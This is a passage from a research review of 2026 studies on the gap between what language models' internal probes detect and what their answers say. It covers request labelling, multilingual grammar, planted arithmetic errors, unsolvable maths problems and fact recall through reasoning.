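Choo and colleagues labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?", for example, needs only outside information. An answer counted as correct only if all three labels were right.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most of the gap came from the first label, where the probe scored 97.3% and the model's answers 78.8%. On whether a request changes anything, the probe scored 99.2% and the answers 98.0%. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model got written definitions and four examples. Some labels follow conventions that are easier to learn from many examples, such as counting "find a hotel" as changing nothing even if the user plans to book one.

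Even the classifiers that saw only the text scored higher than the models' answers. But the probes seem to detect more than wording. On 220 requests with misleading words, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the number requested, the probes scored 58–62% and the text classifiers 36–39%. The paper doesn't report the models' answers to these requests, which would have provided the most informative comparison.

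### Grammar in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared base and post-trained models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains" in place of "remain". They checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability and which it chose when asked in English to pick the correct one. They used no probe, so the gap they measured is between two kinds of output, much like the gap between verification and generation.

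| Base → post-trained, % correct | Sentence probabilities | Answers when asked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 → 79.5 | 73.2 → 74.0 | 11.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 → 76.1 | 84.4 → 82.3 | 1.2 → −6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 → 79.2 | 54.5 → 57.3 | 26.4 → 21.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.4 → 78.1 | 71.4 → 68.7 | 9.0 → 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.5 → 82.4 | 81.9 → 80.5 | 1.5 → 2.0 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7 → 74.6 | 55.0 → 54.8 | 21.7 → 19.8 |

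On average, the gap narrowed from 11.8 to 8.7 points because the sentence probabilities became less reliable, while the accuracy of the answers stayed at about 70%. Part of the decline in reliability may come from the format, since Chen and Jumelet scored post-trained models inside a chat template and base models on plain text.

The base models already had a gap, and its size in each language predicted the gap after post-training, with a rank correlation of 0.603. Chen and Jumelet infer that the gap arises in pretraining. The correlation supports this, but part of it is expected, because in a language that a model hardly knows, the probe's score and the model's score are both close to chance before and after post-training, so the gap is small both times.

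Model size affected the gap more clearly than post-training did. In the seven languages with the most web text, the gap shrank from 23 points at 1 billion parameters to 4 points at 27 billion in the post-trained Gemma 3 models, and from 47 to 7 in the base models. In languages with little web text, the post-trained models' gap stayed at 4 to 5 points because they encoded too little grammar for a large gap to appear.

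### Does reasoning expose a planted error?

Many recent models can reason, which here means writing out intermediate steps before answering. This could narrow the gap because a model that writes down something its internal states represent can use that text when it answers. The extra tokens also give it more computation.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested this on arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large, and had the model continue. In four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUC of at least 0.98. Without reasoning, the models never expressed doubt in their answers.

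They then switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 4B.

| Qwen3 4B | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUC for planted errors | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Correct final answers, original problems | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| Correct final answers, planted errors | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Responses that express doubt | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Average length with planted errors, in tokens | 18.4 | 89.5 |

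Goel and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap, but the last row makes this doubtful. Reasoning models usually write hundreds or thousands of tokens on a mathematics problem, so an average of 89.5 tokens suggests that many responses ended before the model had finished. That would also explain why accuracy fell by more than half on problems without any error. The experiment needs repeating with enough tokens for the model to finish reasoning.

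The study's other main finding is that the probe can't predict which planted errors will lead to a wrong final answer, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53. This is not very surprising, because every problem in this comparison contains an error, and the researchers trained the probe only to detect errors, not to tell which ones the model can recover from.

Part of the probe's success also comes from the text itself. In Qwen2.5 3B, a probe on the average state before the first layer, where the model hasn't yet processed the text, reached about 0.91. However, probes trained on four kinds of error also detected a fifth, with an AUC of at least 0.916, so they didn't depend on signs specific to one kind of error.

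Detecting an error wasn't enough to correct it, either. On 65 problems, having Qwen2.5 3B redo the step before the one the probe flagged corrected 21 answers but made 16 correct answers wrong. Sampling several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score corrected four answers and made one correct answer wrong.

### Problems with no solution

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) uses mathematics problems that are unsolvable because they lack necessary information or contradict themselves. One asks how many licence plates have two letters that must be both different and the same. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 1,170.

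The researchers trained two probes on each model's internal states as it wrote its response. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is unsolvable, and the verdict probe predicts whether the response treats it as unsolvable. On the licence-plate problem, the knowledge probe predicted "unsolvable", while the verdict probe predicted "solvable", which matched the model's invented answer.

The table gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on unsolvable problems. The models marked "reasoning" write out their reasoning steps before answering.

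| | Model says "unsolvable" | Model invents an answer | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking (reasoning) | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking (reasoning) | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 4 31B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

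In all three pairs, the drop was larger in the reasoning model. But Gemma, the only model in the study without a reasoning partner, had the largest drop, so reasoning is not necessary for a large mismatch. The models in each pair also went through different post-training, which may have changed more than how much they reason.

Knowledge probes scored higher on the reasoning models than on their instruct partners, for example 0.872 against 0.790 for Qwen3 4B. The reasoning models' larger mismatch may partly reflect internal states that represent the problem better, without an equal improvement in their verdicts. The probes were far from perfect, and the main analysis doesn't compare them with a classifier that sees only the problem's text.

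In the reasoning models, the knowledge probe worked about as well near the start of the reasoning as later on, while the verdict probe started out less accurate and improved until the final answer. This suggests that the models represented the flaw early and that much of the reasoning after that went into determining the answer.

When Xiros and colleagues told the models they could declare a problem unsolvable, the models did so more often but rarely gave up on solvable problems. Only the verdict probe's prediction changed in 19–35% of cases, and only the knowledge probe's changed in 7–18%. The standard prompt asks the model to solve the problem, so some of the gap may come from models following that instruction too literally.

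It is less clear whether the models use the directions the probes found. Shifting the internal states along those directions made the Qwen3 instruct models declare more problems unsolvable, but did not change Gemma's or Llama's answers.

Among the related results that Xiros and colleagues cite, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) found that training for reasoning makes models worse at declining to answer, while Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the internal signal of an unanswerable problem gets stronger during reasoning. Training with automatically checked answers could help explain this combination. If every training problem has a correct answer, the model is never rewarded for saying that a problem has none.

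### Reasoning as a way to retrieve facts

Reasoning helps more when the model has stored the answer but can't produce it directly. Calderon and colleagues studied facts that models could not recall without reasoning. In models optimised for reasoning, thinking first recovered 40–65% of these facts when the model had stored them, but only 5–15% when it had not. Across the leading models, 10–20% of all facts were accessible only through reasoning.

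Reasoning could raise these scores without improving recall. It makes the answers more varied, so one of several attempts is more likely to be right, and it can let the model derive an answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues consider better recall the simplest explanation, since these questions need no derivation and the gains were concentrated among stored facts. That concentration isn't conclusive, because facts that a model has not stored may also be harder to guess. Their test for a stored fact relies on the model's output in a helpful context, so a probe might classify some facts differently.

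*Thinking to Recall* identifies two ways in which reasoning helps with simple factual questions. Some of the benefit comes from the extra tokens alone, whatever their content, because the model can do more computation while it writes them. The rest comes from writing down related facts, which makes the answer easier to retrieve. But if the model invents a fact in its reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. The researchers improved accuracy by favouring reasoning that stated facts and invented none.

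Reasoning models may not fully use their ability to recall facts through reasoning unless developers train it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of general-knowledge questions. The models recalled facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction such models don't need for mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers (RLVR) could improve their recall.

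Reinforcement learning can't reward a correct answer the model never gives, but reasoning may help with this problem. If reasoning produces that answer even occasionally, training can make the reasoning more common. Models might then give some of the correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked first but that the models never generated in 1,000 attempts. Testing this would require letting the same models reason about the same questions.

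These results don't conflict with those on unsolvable problems. The answer to a factual question is something the model has stored, and reasoning gives it more chances to find it. When a mathematics problem is flawed but calls for a number, the model has to object without being asked, and more reasoning also gives it more chances to construct a plausible answer.

### From small open models to frontier models

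Outsiders generally can't probe the leading commercial models, so the evidence from probes comes from much smaller ones. Choo and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results hold for substantially larger models or for explicit reasoning modes. They switched off Qwen3's reasoning, and Chen and Jumelet did the same for every model that had it, so the gaps they report were measured only with reasoning off.

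The gap seems to shrink as models get larger when the prompt contains everything needed for the answer. Qwen3 14B nearly matched its probe on grammar once the order of the options was balanced. On logic, Villuri and colleagues' probe had almost no lead over the answer scores of an 8-billion-parameter model. Closed models handled the parallel phrases well from prompts alone. A frontier model is therefore unlikely to have the 65-point gap of a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

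In two other areas, there is less evidence that larger models have a smaller gap. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often failed to recall stored facts without reasoning. On unsolvable problems, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model had a larger mismatch than the 4-billion-parameter one, and Gemma 4 31B had the largest in the study. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial models, and the comparison covers few model families.

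Good answers from a closed model also can't rule out a gap. GPT-5.2's score of 0.90 on the Latin phrases shows that its answers are useful, but a probe on its internal states might score 0.99 or do no better than the answers. Outside researchers could learn more by repeating these tests on the largest models with public weights, with reasoning switched on and off. For closed models, the developers would have to run the probes at each stage of post-training and publish the results, or give outside researchers access to do so.
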